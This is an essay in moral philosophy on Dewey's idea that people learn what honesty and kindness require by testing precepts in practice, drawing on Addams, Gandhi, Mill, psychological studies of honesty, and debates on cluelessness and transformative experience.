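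Dewey distinguished prizing something, which is liking it or caring for it directly, from appraising it, which is judging whether to prize it given what it takes to get it and what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who loves ice cream but finds that it gives her stomach aches. She considers giving it up, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind, and works out what each would be like. She chooses the lactose-free kind because it tastes just as good and pills are a nuisance. She began by merely prizing ice cream, and after appraising it she wants something slightly different and knows why.

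Many people prize frankness much as they might prize ice cream. They enjoy saying what they think. A frank man who appraises his frankness may notice that his friends have stopped telling him things, and that he cares more about their trust than about the pleasure of speaking his mind. He may still like being frank, but he will probably choose more carefully when to be.

An appraisal always takes some likings for granted. The woman with the ice cream, for example, never asks whether she is right to dislike stomach aches. Dewey accepted this, and wrote that judgment at some point reaches "the brute act of holding something dear". He thought a person could appraise that liking on another occasion, but critics object that judging the results of a trial always requires a standard from outside it.

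### How the means can change the end

Dewey thought that we do not fully know what our end is until we know how we would reach it. This contrasts with the common view that we first choose our ends and then look for the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a walker heading for a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log that would reach across, but it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. After working out how she would get to the lake, she no longer wants to go.

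One might say that her real end was always a pleasant walk with no injuries, and that she learned only some facts about the route. The encyclopedia's other example is harder to explain this way. A man who normally buys cheap, durable clothes needs a suit for job interviews. His usual priorities do not settle the choice, because the suit is meant to get him a better-paid job, after which he will probably care more about style. He has to decide, with the suits in front of him, how much style should count. Perhaps some deeper aim of his had already fixed the answer, but he could not have said what it was before he went shopping.

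Moral precepts often need weighing in the same way. The sons at their father's bedside may learn how much honesty and kindness each matter here only when they see whether he is asking for the truth or for comfort. On Dewey's view, their earlier weighings are useful evidence but cannot decide the new case, because it may differ in an important way.

### One full cycle

In *Experience and Thinking*, Dewey divided reflective experience into five parts: perplexity, a tentative interpretation, a careful survey of the facts, a more exact hypothesis, and an action that tests it. If one adds his account of value judgments, a person who learns what a precept asks goes through something like these steps:

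1. A habit fails.
2. The person states the problem.
3. She proposes a precept, or a new version of an old one.
4. She forecasts the returns and her own reactions.
5. She acts on the precept.
6. She notes the actual returns and reactions.
7. She keeps the precept, restates it or drops it.

Dewey did not think every moral struggle starts such a cycle. *Ethics reconstructed*, a chapter on Dewey by the philosopher Steven Fesmire, describes the contrast Dewey drew between two people. A bank employee tempted to embezzle knows quite well that it is wrong, so he has little to reflect on. A citizen whose country is fighting a war that her religion condemns has two conflicting duties, so she has to think.

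Here is how the cycle might go for honesty. A man has always kept bad news from his wife until it is certain, because he doesn't want to worry her for nothing. His doctor finds a lump and does a biopsy, and the man says nothing for the nine days it takes to get the result. The result shows nothing wrong, and he tells his wife over dinner, expecting her to be relieved. She is, for about a minute, and then she is angrier than he has seen her in years.

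At first he thinks he told her clumsily, in which case he would only have to learn to break news more gently. But when he asks her about it, she says that he was short with her for nine days and she assumed he resented her sister's visit. So the problem is that he hid something that was affecting her. A different diagnosis would have led him to a different precept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of rethinking to how a failed treatment can lead a doctor to reconsider what is wrong with the patient.

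The precept he proposes is "tell her about anything that worries me, as soon as it does". He goes over likely conversations in his head, a process Dewey called dramatic rehearsal. He expects that she will sometimes worry about things that come to nothing, that she will stop misreading his moods, and that he will feel less alone. He also asks whether he would want to know if she were the one having a biopsy, and sees at once that he would. *Human Nature and Conduct* recommends this question, which Dewey took to be the useful part of Kant's test of universal law. Dewey thought it protected people from seeing what they want to see, and especially from thinking "just this once" or "nobody need know".

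Five weeks later, the man's employer announces that it will cut jobs. He tells his wife that evening and passes on the latest rumours every evening afterwards. As he expected, she no longer takes his bad temper personally. She also suggests putting off buying a car, which had not occurred to him. But by the third week she is sleeping badly, and she asks him to stop bringing home rumours. He is also surprised to feel better each time he passes one on, and he notices that she feels worse. He had prized that relief, but now that he appraises it, he is rather ashamed of it.

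The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists new regrets, complaints and disapprovals as the kinds of evidence against a precept, but adds that none should be taken at face value. A regret may come from an old habit that has not yet faded, and a complaint may be unreasonable. The man's wife may be sleeping badly because of the jobs rather than the rumours. He can partly check this by keeping the rumours to himself for a fortnight.

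He does, and she sleeps better. So he restates the precept as "tell her about a worry if it may affect her or she is likely to notice it, and tell her again when something changes". His aim has changed too. At first he wanted to save her from worrying, but now he wants her to be able to plan and not have to guess what is wrong with him.

A sensible friend, drawing on his own marriage, might have told him most of this in five minutes. But the friend couldn't have told him that this particular woman copes well with bad news and badly with rumours. How he can be honest and kind to her depends partly on such facts, so someone had to find them out, though he could have learned some of them by asking her.

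### Why this is not blind trial and error

*Experience and Thinking* contrasts reflective experience with what Dewey called "cut and try", in which a person does one thing after another until something works, then adopts it as a rule of thumb. He sees that the act and the result are connected, but not how.

Suppose the man with the biopsy had learned in this way. After the angry dinner he tells his wife everything, and she sleeps badly. He goes back to telling her nothing, and she is angry again. Then one Saturday he happens to mention some bad news while they are out for a walk, and she takes it well. From then on he saves all bad news for Saturday walks. This could work for years. But one Monday the hospital calls with a question that they have to answer by Wednesday, and he doesn't know what to do, because he never found out whether the walk had helped, or the calm of the weekend, or that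 he had stopped repeating himself. Dewey argued that someone who knows in detail what a result depends on can check whether those conditions hold in a new case, and can sometimes supply one that is missing.

The difference is one of degree. Dewey said that we never get wholly beyond trial and error, because even the most careful forecast leaves out some connections and so misses some consequences. The reflective husband also failed to foresee the trouble with the rumours, but because he had made a definite forecast, he could tell which part of it had gone wrong.

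It would be a mistake to go through the seven steps before every remark. A man who did so whenever his wife asked about his day would strain the marriage. LaFollette explains that, for pragmatists, people deliberate mainly to form and change habits, which then guide most of what they do, and do not normally deliberate over each act. After a year or two, the husband in the example will probably mention some worries and keep quiet about others without thinking about it, and he will need to reflect again only when the new habit fails.

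### Rules, principles and the respect owed to old ones

In the 1932 edition of *Ethics*, written with James Tufts, Dewey distinguished principles from rules. *Dewey and Dancy and the Moral Authority of Rules* (Spector, 2007) quotes the central passage. For Dewey, a rule is something people just apply, whereas a principle is "a tool for analyzing a special situation". A principle does not command anyone to do or avoid anything, and whether an act is right depends on the situation as a whole.

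"Be honest with the people close to you" can serve as a rule or a principle. A man who treats it as a rule may ask only whether he said anything false. Since he said nothing about the biopsy, he may conclude he did nothing wrong. If he treats it as a principle, he will ask what his wife believed during those nine days, what she did because of that belief, and how she would feel when she found out.

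In another passage that Spector quotes, Dewey says that principles come from experience. Situations resemble one another, so people carry over what they learn in one to the next. Through language, teaching and tradition, they combine this experience with other people's and form general ideas from it. They go wrong when they forget this origin and treat the principles as superior to the cases they came from.

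The same origin is a reason to take old principles seriously. *Human Nature and Conduct* describes a long record of past experiments in conduct, which has given many principles a "well earned prestige", and Dewey called it "the height of foolishness" to disregard them lightly. A young couple who decide that jealousy is irrational and that they needn't tell each other about affairs are setting aside the results of a great many earlier trials. They could still be right, and Dewey thought it equally foolish not to notice when an old principle works badly under new conditions. But they would do well to find out what happened to other couples who had the same idea.

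Age alone is weak evidence of a moral rule's worth, however. Dewey pointed out that some rules began by accident, or under pressures that vanished long ago, and survive because people in authority call them sacred and shield them from criticism. The rule that a wife must obey her husband lasted a very long time, and for most of it, wives who reported that it worked badly had little chance of changing it. A principle deserves respect for having been tested, and to judge whether it has been, we need to know whether the people living under it were free to say how well it worked.

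Spector, who teaches architecture, thinks Dewey was too quick to deny rules any authority. Spector's example is the building code. An architect may believe that an unusual arrangement of exits would suit a building better. But a fire may not come for decades, and when it does, the people inside and the firefighters will expect the exits to follow the code. So except in extreme circumstances, the architect should follow the code because it is the code. Spector regards this as a pragmatist argument, since it justifies obedience by its results.

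Something similar is true in a marriage. If a wife knows that her husband uses honesty as a tool for analysing each situation, she has to wonder what he concluded this time. She can rely on him more easily if there are some things he never lies about. He might learn this by trial too, perhaps after she catches him in a kind, carefully considered lie and stops believing his reassurances. He would then have a good reason to stop experimenting with honesty on a few questions, such as whether he has been faithful.

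## Consequences that show only when a precept is acted on

The man with the biopsy thought hard before he changed his precept about bad news, but he did not foresee that nightly rumours would keep his wife awake. Careful people make such mistakes for at least four reasons. They don't know enough about cause and effect. Other people respond to what they do and how they do it. The precept conflicts with other duties in situations nobody had in mind. And people who expect a precept to be too burdensome don't act on it, so they never see the evidence that would correct them.

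### Why foresight fails

Suppose a woman decides to be kind to her newly widowed father by doing his shopping. She doesn't know that he has talked to the same three people at the shop every morning for years, and that nothing else gets him out of the house. By spring he rarely goes out. She could have found out about the three people by asking him, but perhaps not how much he needed them, because he may not have realised it himself until he stopped seeing them.

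People are especially hard to predict because they form a view of why you did what you did. Suppose a colleague who is about to give a talk asks what you think of his ugly suit. According to an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the psychologist Emma Levine found that when the truth would hurt and a lie would comfort, speakers often think it best to say nothing, which spares them the guilt of lying, but listeners would rather hear the lie. If your colleague notices that you haven't mentioned his suit, he may feel anxious about it.

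Arguments lead to similar misreadings. In *You can't handle the truth!*, Dorison and Minson found across four preregistered studies with 1,707 participants that people overestimated how threatened their opponents felt, and that this made them more confident of winning those opponents over. A man arguing with his sister about their mother's care may wrongly take her annoyance as a sign that she is starting to see his point.

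Collisions with other duties are hard to foresee because they depend on details nobody would think to write into a precept. In the case of the ugly suit, most people think you should tell your colleague the truth if he asks the day before the talk, but many approve of a lie if he is already wearing the suit and has nothing to change into. Levine (2020) also observes that people tend to conflate honesty and benevolence. Someone who thinks of them as one virtue will not expect them to conflict, and may be slow to notice when they do. If you tell a colleague you are competing with that he presents badly, your honesty may benefit you more than him.

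When people avoid something because of a mistaken belief, they miss the experience that could correct it. In Quartz's *Psychologists have great news for people afraid of being totally honest*, Levine explains that people who avoid complete honesty rarely get accurate feedback about its effects. They also seldom see anyone else being completely honest, and may conclude that nobody wants it.

Someone who overestimates the benefits of frankness will be frank, and his friends will soon correct him, but someone who overestimates the harm will keep quiet and may hold that belief for life. So one would expect people's settled beliefs about the consequences of following a precept to be too pessimistic more often than too optimistic. Some pessimistic beliefs are correct, though. For example, many people who have never told their employer exactly what they think of him are probably right to keep quiet.

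### Jane Addams and the shipping clerk

In 1889 Jane Addams co-founded Hull House in Chicago, a settlement house whose residents lived in a poor district and tried to be useful to their neighbours. In *Problems of Poverty*, a chapter of *Twenty Years at Hull-House*, she describes the winter after the World's Fair of 1893, when so many men were out of work that they crowded into police stations and the corridors of the city hall to sleep. The city's charities were only beginning to organise. A young man from Boston ran the main office of a new bureau set up to organise them, and Addams tried to follow the instructions she had received.

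A shipping clerk Addams had known for a long time lost his job and came to the relief station at Hull House four or five times to get help for his family. She told him there was work on the drainage canal and suggested that he ought to try for it before asking for relief. He said he had always worked indoors and could not endure outdoor work in winter. She was too uncertain to be severe with him, but she held to her instructions. He never asked for relief again. He dug on the canal for two days, caught pneumonia, and died a week later, leaving two small children.

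Addams's rule had been to send a man to any work he could find before helping him. She does not say what she had expected from it, but it was fairly clearly meant to save scarce relief for families who couldn't earn a living. The clerk's death convinced her that "life cannot be administered by definite rules and regulations". She came to think that you must know something of a man's life and habits as a whole before you can deal wisely with his difficulties, and that if you treat one episode in isolation you are almost sure to blunder.

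She already knew this man, and he had told her the fact that mattered, but she did not let it count against the rule. So she learned less about clerks and canals than about how much weight to give a person's own account of what he can bear, which she might have learned from wiser instructions.

One death is also weak evidence against definite rules. Pneumonia killed many people at that time, including people who had not done canal work. A rule excusing men unused to outdoor work would have spared the clerk the digging and still been definite. A relief station that serves hundreds of strangers needs definite rules because nobody there has time to learn each person's life and habits.

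During the same winter, Addams foresaw another danger by reasoning. She sat on a committee that employed men to sweep the streets, and she wanted to pay them 75 cents for half a day's work instead of a dollar for a whole day's. She argued that cheap emergency labour might permanently lower wages, leaving the men worse off when they returned to their normal jobs. She could not persuade the committee, so she resigned, and the question led her to do perhaps the most serious economic reading of her life. Her worry about wages rested on general knowledge of how labour markets work, but general knowledge would not have told her how one clerk would stand up to two days of digging in the cold.

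A woman came to Hull House for supplies and medicine one winter, when she was ill and her family had pawned most of its furniture. Two years later she invited Addams to supper, because she couldn't bear to have Addams remember the family as they had been in the one bad winter of her twelve years of marriage. Charity workers who meet people only when they are in trouble see an unrepresentative part of their lives, which is a poor basis for predicting what a particular kind of help will do.

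Addams wrote that the clerk's two children had suffered for the lesson she learned, and she kept track of them for years afterwards. The person who learns from a trial is often not the person it harms, which is a good reason to take warnings like the clerk's seriously before starting one.

### Gandhi's miscalculation

In the spring of 1919 Gandhi called on Indians to resist the Rowlatt Act, a new law that let the British government in India imprison suspects without trial. His method, satyagraha, meant breaking certain laws openly and without violence, and accepting the punishment. In his *Autobiography*, he describes how his expectations proved wrong.

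The campaign began well in Bombay on 6 April. Shops closed, crowds marched, and volunteers sold two of Gandhi's banned books in the streets. Each cost four annas, a quarter of a rupee, but many buyers gave all the money they had with them, and one paid fifty rupees. The next morning Gandhi held a meeting for people to pledge to use Indian-made goods and to support unity between Hindus and Muslims. Only a handful came. This did not surprise him, because he had already noticed that people preferred exciting work to quiet effort.

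Gandhi then set out for the Punjab. The police ordered him not to enter it, and when he refused to obey, they took him back to Bombay. News of his arrest enraged people there. A crowd threw brickbats, and mounted police charged it with lances. Gandhi complained to the police commissioner, Griffith, who said that people would quickly take to breaking the law but would not understand the duty to stay peaceful. Gandhi replied that "the people are not by nature violent, but peaceful", and said he would be pained and surprised to find there had been disturbances in Ahmedabad.

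Gandhi had spent much time among the mill-workers of Ahmedabad. But when they heard a rumour that the police had arrested his colleague Anasuyabehn, they rioted, and a crowd killed a sergeant. In nearby towns, somebody murdered a government officer and others tried to pull up the railway line. Gandhi fasted for three days and suspended his civil disobedience campaign. Soon afterwards, he told a public meeting in Nadiad that he had made a "Himalayan miscalculation".

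Gandhi explained that he had asked people to disobey unjust laws before they had learned to obey just ones willingly. Most people obey many laws only because they fear the penalty. He gave the example of an honest man who would never steal, even if no law forbade it, but who feels no remorse about riding a bicycle after dark without a light. Presumably, someone who obeys only out of fear has no reason to restrain himself once the fear is gone. Gandhi now added conditions to his precept, holding that only people who had scrupulously obeyed the laws of their own free will could judge which ones were unjust, and that only they had the right to break some of them, in well-defined circumstances.

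He also decided that before restarting a mass campaign he would need tested volunteers to explain these conditions and keep people to them. This did not go as he expected either. Few people volunteered, those who did would not train regularly, and the number of new recruits shrank. But the revised precept did change his conduct. When friends urged him to defy the government's order and enter the Punjab, he refused, though he had defied the same order in April. He thought that going without a peaceful atmosphere would be like fanning a flame.

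Some of Gandhi's supporters objected that if he waited for peace everywhere, there would never be a mass campaign. They had a point, since in 1922 he halted another campaign after a crowd at Chauri Chaura burned down a police station with the policemen inside.

The riots do not establish that Gandhi's diagnosis was right. He had told Griffith that the government had provoked people by keeping him out of the Punjab, where he would have helped keep the peace. Police in Delhi had also fired on a procession a week before the Bombay march. If provocation was the main cause, untrained crowds might have stayed peaceful under a government that behaved better, and Gandhi would have learned something different about when to disobey.

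It is also unclear how much Gandhi needed to run the campaign to see his mistake. He wrote that he wondered how he could have missed something so obvious, though most mistakes look obvious afterwards. Griffith's forecast was better, but by then he had heard about Ahmedabad, and a police chief who expects disorder from every protest will sometimes be right. Gandhi also had a warning before the riots, when turnout for the pledges was poor. He read it correctly but did not draw the conclusion he reached a few days later.

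### Experiments on honesty and kindness

Addams and Gandhi expected less harm than they caused, and they found this out because they acted. In psychologists' experiments, people mostly expect honesty and kindness to turn out worse than they do. This pattern would make sense if people avoid acting when they fear a bad result, and so never learn that their forecast was too gloomy.

In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) randomly assigned people to follow one of three instructions in every conversation for three days: be completely honest, be kind, or, for the control group, only pay attention to how they communicated. Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)* defines honesty in the study as speaking in accordance with one's beliefs, thoughts and feelings. Other people only imagined following one of the instructions for three days and predicted how it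 would go.

The forecasters expected honesty to make them less happy than kindness or attention would, and to damage their relationships. Taya Cohen told The Common Reader that she and her fellow researcher Levine had also worried that the project might tear relationships apart.

The honest group felt at least as connected to other people as the kind group and the control group did. They also reported better long-term well-being than the control group, and more improvement in their relationships. People did not make the same mistake when predicting what it would be like to be kind or attentive, so their wrong predictions about honesty do not seem to come from a general inability to imagine three days of unusual behaviour.

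Levine and Cohen then ran two preregistered laboratory studies of conversations that people tend to avoid. In one, participants honestly answered personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them, and a week later they reported more meaning in their lives. In the other, participants gave honest negative feedback to someone close to them. Levine and Cohen concluded that people misjudge how honesty will feel mainly because they overestimate how badly others will react to it.

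This is good evidence that imagining a precept is a poor substitute for acting on it. But few participants will have had to decide within three days whether to confess an affair, and a friendship damaged by an honest remark may take months to end. The participants were volunteers, and much of the evidence is self-reported. They could also decide for themselves what complete honesty required, so someone who thought it never required volunteering an opinion could have found the three days easy. Averages can also hide a few very bad outcomes among many that were better than expected.

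Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, say that researchers know a lot about whether people lie when they act alone and cannot be caught, as when they report a die roll for money, but much less about honesty between people who depend on each other. So the three-day experiment is unusual in what it studies, and it would be unwise to conclude much from it alone.

The experiments mainly give people who already make exceptions for kindness a reason to suspect that they make too many. The results do not mean that kind lies are never justified. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, conclude that honest feedback tends to improve relationships, especially when people give it in a way that is easy to accept. But they also conclude that needless honesty, such as telling someone you dislike her present or her cooking, can harm relationships.

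Expressing gratitude is much easier than criticizing someone, but people misjudge it in a similar way. Le (2026), in *How honesty shapes the personal and interpersonal benefits of gratitude*, notes that expressing it greatly helps relationships but can still be difficult. For their 2018 paper *Undervaluing Gratitude*, the psychologists Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley asked people to write a letter of thanks to someone who had affected their lives and predict how the recipient would feel, then asked the recipients how they felt. The writers expected the recipients to feel more awkward and less happy than they actually did. The writers worried about finding the right words, while the recipients cared more about the warmth of the letter.

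Kumar and Epley later found the same thing with small acts of kindness. In a Chicago park, they let people give a stranger a cup of hot chocolate, and the strangers were more pleased than the givers expected. The givers seem to have thought mostly about the chocolate, while the strangers also noticed that somebody had been nice to them. As usual, the effect of the manner was hard to predict, but here it made things go better than expected.

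Someone who avoids writing a thank-you letter because she expects it to be embarrassing could correct that expectation by reading Kumar and Epley's paper, but she may still not know whether a letter would embarrass her own aunt.

### Honesty between couples

The volunteers in the three-day experiment may mostly have told small truths. Le, Chee and colleagues (2025), in *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate*, studied harder ones. They brought 214 couples, together for fifteen years on average, into a laboratory. Each person had privately written down two things they wanted their partner to change. The researchers chose the less comfortable topic that the person was willing to raise and gave the couple six minutes to discuss it.

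Both partners felt worse after one asked the other to change than after an ordinary chat about their day. But when the person asking felt they had been more honest, both partners reported feeling better and being more satisfied with the relationship. The same was true when the other partner thought the request was honest, and that partner was then also more motivated to change. Some of the same benefits appeared when observers judged honesty by comparing what people had written with what they said out loud.

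The researchers' own forecasts were partly wrong. Most of the benefits of honesty appeared straight away, and only a few were still detectable three months later, whereas they had expected honesty to hurt at first and do most of its good later. They also found no support for their prediction that couples would do best when the listener judged the speaker's honesty accurately.

They also found no consistent sign that honesty worked better when people were gentle and worse when they were blunt. The ugly suit example suggests that manner matters more than this, but it is hard to tell what bluntness does when hardly anyone in the sample was blunt. Observers rated the speakers' bluntness at an average of 1.74 on a five-point scale, perhaps because people behave better when a researcher is filming them.

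The larger weakness is that nobody assigned these couples to be more or less honest. Le and colleagues found that most of the results held after accounting for how satisfied the couples had been beforehand, though earlier satisfaction could explain some of the longer-term results. Couples may also find it easier to be honest when they have less to hide. The speakers rated their own honesty at 6.58 out of 7 on average, so the study mostly compares very honest people with slightly less honest ones. It also left out any topic that a person refused to discuss, so it can't show whether the conversations people most expect to go badly would do so.

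### Consequences that nobody ever sees

All this evidence concerns consequences that show up within days or months. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that these are a tiny part of an action's consequences. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who destroys a village but spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

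Lenman thought that even ordinary acts can have far-reaching consequences, because they affect which people are born, and those people affect who is born after them. If an honest conversation keeps a couple up until midnight, they may conceive a different child from the one they would have had, and in a thousand years much of the population may be different. Nobody will ever find out whether that was better. If Lenman is right, a person who tries out a precept seems to learn almost nothing about the consequences of following it.

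One reply is that the unseen consequences cancel out. The conversation is as likely to lead to a distant saint as to a distant tyrant, so people can ignore both and consider only what they can foresee. Lenman doubted that we are entitled to treat the two as equally likely. He thought that even if we are, the visible consequences would give us only a weak reason to act. He compared this to choosing between two military plans on which countless lives depend, when the only difference you know of is that one would injure a dog.

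In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves defended the view that unseen consequences cancel out in simple cases, where we have no more reason to expect good remote effects than bad ones. She thought the serious difficulty lay in cases where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Whether to tell your wife that you dislike her soup is a simple case, but Addams's question about relief is probably a harder one, since there are plausible arguments both that generous relief strengthens families over generations and that it weakens them.

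Lenman's target was consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends only on their consequences. The claim that people learn a precept's practical content by living by it does not depend on that view. "Be kind" requires people to attend to the effects they could know about, and nobody who hears the story thinks the bandit misunderstood kindness when he spared the woman. He could learn what the precept requires of him without a list of her descendants. Lenman's objection is a more serious problem for anyone who, like Dewey, wants to test how good a precept is by its consequences.

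Many consequences of an action appear too late for the person who acted to see them, or appear somewhere else. Kumar and Epley found that people who had been treated kindly were more generous to a stranger afterwards, which the person who was kind to them would normally never learn. A couple who hide from their son that he was adopted may see only a contented child for thirty years. They would learn more about the effects of hiding it by asking adults who found out late that they were adopted than by waiting to see.

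## Our own reactions to living by a precept

A couple who hide an adoption from their son may never see how the secret affected him, but they can notice how they feel about keeping it. Reactions are a separate source of knowledge from returns, because two people can get the same returns and value them differently. Suppose two sisters each tell their mother, truthfully, that they would rather not have lunch with her every Sunday. She takes it well both times and joins a bridge club, as both sisters expected. The elder sister expected relief, but she misses the lunches more each month. The younger expected guilt, but by the third week she has stopped thinking about it.

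If the elder sister had asked the younger how it felt, the answer would have misled her. She also learned about honesty from her own reaction. She had thought that being honest meant telling her mother she was bored. She now thinks the boredom was a mood, and that you can be honest without presenting every mood as a settled wish.

### Mill's crisis

John Stuart Mill's education was an unusually long trial of one idea of the good life. His father, James Mill, was an ally of Jeremy Bentham, who held that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, the boy began Greek at three and Latin at eight, under his father's daily supervision, so that he could lead the next generation of radicals. He read Bentham at fifteen. From then on, he wrote in his *Autobiography* (1873), he wanted to reform the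 world and identified his own happiness entirely with that aim.

In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and in low spirits, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised that he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. He kept working out of habit, and gave speeches he could hardly remember later. He thought he could not bear more than a year of this. About six months later he read, in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, how Marmontel as a boy had promised his bereaved family that he would be everything to them. Mill wept, and was relieved to find that he could still feel something. In 1828 he read Wordsworth's poems, which did him more good than anything else had.

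Mill had been taught that praise and blame could permanently attach pleasure to the public good. He came to think that these attachments are artificial and that a habit of analysis wears them away unless something else nourishes the feelings. He still believed that caring about mankind was one of the surest sources of happiness, but knowing this, he wrote, "did not give me the feeling". He concluded that people become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness, and that they need to cultivate their feelings as well as their intellect.

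Mill learned this by imagining the reforms, since none of them had happened yet. That seems to support reflection, but for years he had congratulated himself on the certain happiness the same goal would bring him, so living for it had presumably changed how he felt when he imagined reaching it. He may also have been wrong in 1826, and might have been delighted if Parliament had passed all his reforms. He was depressed when he asked himself the question, and depressed people are poor judges of what they would enjoy.

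### Whether one life can disconfirm a theory

Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, reads Mill's life as a test that Bentham's idea of the good failed. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes her criterion that an idea of the good has to give a person a way of understanding herself that she finds compelling and that can explain and resolve her predicament. Bentham's theory could neither explain Mill's despair nor suggest a remedy. On Anderson's reading, Mill needed a theory that ranks some goods, such as beauty and dignity, above others and treats the higher pleasures as ways of recognising excellence.

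A follower of Bentham can reply that Mill's crisis does not contradict the theory. The theory says that a life without pleasure is going badly, and Mill's life had little pleasure in it and was going badly. If a man lost his appetite from reading too much about nutrition, nobody would conclude that nutritionists were wrong about food. Anderson can answer that an idea of the good is supposed to guide the person who holds it, so it is defective if they cannot live by it. This is reasonable, but then the argument depends partly on that requirement, which Mill's experience did not establish. Mill said he never wavered in thinking that happiness was the test of all rules of conduct. He changed his mind about how to get it and what it required.

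Others read the crisis differently. The editor's introduction to Liberty Fund's *Mill on Ethics & Religion* suggests that it made Mill feel the force of a common objection to utilitarianism, that the theory gives people no motive to do what it recommends. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, considers whether Mill's tastes simply changed, as children lose their sweet tooth and come to like olives. Clark rejects this because Mill experienced the change as a discovery of needs that his education had starved. But people often describe a change of taste as a discovery about themselves, so Mill's experience does not settle the matter.

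The evidence is also imperfect. Mill wrote that after Wordsworth he was never again subject to his habitual depression, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it recurred throughout his life. If it did, the new outlook was less of a cure than he thought. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls the book notoriously guarded and notes that Mill cut emotional passages about his father from an earlier draft. Mill also persuaded his friend and fellow reformer John Roebuck to read Wordsworth, but Roebuck preferred Byron, whom Mill had found unbearable during the crisis. Mill said that Roebuck's instincts were all for action and struggle, and as far as we know, Roebuck never doubted that reform would make him happy.

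Schliesser describes a much larger experiment with ideas like Bentham's. The manufacturer Robert Owen ran the mill village of New Lanark in Scotland on the principle that people become happy by promoting the happiness of the community. By all accounts the mill was very profitable, and Owen thought it had proved his principles universal. But he shared no data, and profits and good order are returns, which do not show whether any of the villagers wondered what it was all for.

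One life can refute a claim about everyone, such as that anyone taught to associate pleasure with the public good will keep enjoying the pursuit of it. It can also suggest a possibility that nobody had considered, which is probably the main value of Mill's example. But we can't tell from his life alone whether his trouble came from Bentham's idea of the good, James Mill's teaching methods, overwork, or an illness that would have come anyway.

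### Learning what matters

Mill had to work out from his feelings what he cared about, and the philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks this is a normal way to reason. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), he describes an acquaintance called Michelle who looked after plants in offices. She tried to revive a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, because replacing it would have been expensive. The tree recovered, and she was surprised by how much she had enjoyed the work. She concluded that she liked the challenge of bringing living things back to health, so she wanted her next job to involve it.

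Millgram compares pleasure to observation. If you believe there is milk in the refrigerator, you can open the door and look. If you think something is worth having, you can get it and see whether you are pleased or disappointed. Both checks can mislead, since conjurors deceive people's eyes and drugs give pleasures that aren't worth having. But people who ignored either would struggle to correct their mistakes.

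If pleasure is evidence that something is good, it need not be what people are after. Millgram thinks that hedonists, who say people are after pleasure, make the same mistake as someone who thinks the purpose of inquiry is to feel convinced. If you only wanted to feel convinced, you could spend your time with persuasive people. If you stop enjoying a friend's company, you may start to wonder whether something is wrong with the friendship, even if you didn't make friends with him for pleasure.

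The cause of a reaction can be hard to identify, however. Millgram also describes Pat, who worked as a waitress in New York while trying to become a dancer. She began each job with enthusiasm, came to hate it, fought with the boss and got fired. She was crying all the time, but it took her a long while to see that waitressing was the cause. Someone who is miserable after months of trying to be completely honest may also find it hard to tell why. She might be tired of honesty or of the friends she is being honest with, or she might be sleeping badly.

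In his book *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram calls this kind of learning "practical induction". Buckareff, who reviewed the book, gives the example of concluding that Guinness is worth drinking because each pint he has drunk was worth drinking. But he also raises an objection based on the work of Gilbert Harman. He may have only predicted that he will enjoy the next pint, when he already wanted a beer he would enjoy. On that view, people learn from experience what satisfies their existing desires, but never what to want.

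Millgram replies that when people enter a new area of life, they often have no existing desire that the new facts could help them satisfy. Buckareff is not sure that this answers the objection, and it is hard to be sure, because one can always suppose that Michelle already had a vague desire for satisfying work. The question may not matter much for someone learning what a precept requires. A man who is ashamed of how good it felt to pass his worries on to his wife has learned to give her peace of mind more weight, whether he has acquired a new aim or understood an old one better. The objection would matter more if he had not cared about her to begin with.

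### Experiences nobody can value beforehand

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines that you can become a vampire, once and irreversibly. All your friends have done it and say it is wonderful, but they can't explain to a human what it is like. You can't compare the two lives, because you don't know what one of them is like. Your friends' advice is also suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

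In a later talk, Paul gives the example of someone in Thailand choosing between pineapple and durian for breakfast. Some people compare eating durian to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer, and others call it the king of fruits. If you have never tasted durian, you can't choose by asking which taste you prefer. This hardly matters for breakfast, but Paul thinks people deciding whether to have a first child are in the same position.

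Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out the reasoning. To choose rationally, a person puts a value on each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. In choices about her own life, much of an outcome's value lies in what it would be like to live it. Paul thinks she finds this out by imagining it, and that she cannot imagine a kind of experience she has never had, so she can't begin the calculation. If the experience would also change what she cares about, she has to decide whether to go by her present preferences or her later ones.

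Paul suggests basing the choice on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you will become. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. One problem is that if an unknown experience could be bad enough to outweigh everything else, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. Another is that a person choosing between two such experiences would discover something either way.

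Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), however, argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of an experience even if they can't know what it will be like. This seems right in at least some cases. Someone who has never broken a leg can be confident that she wouldn't enjoy it. Having a child is also less strange than becoming a vampire, because most people have looked after somebody and lost sleep before.

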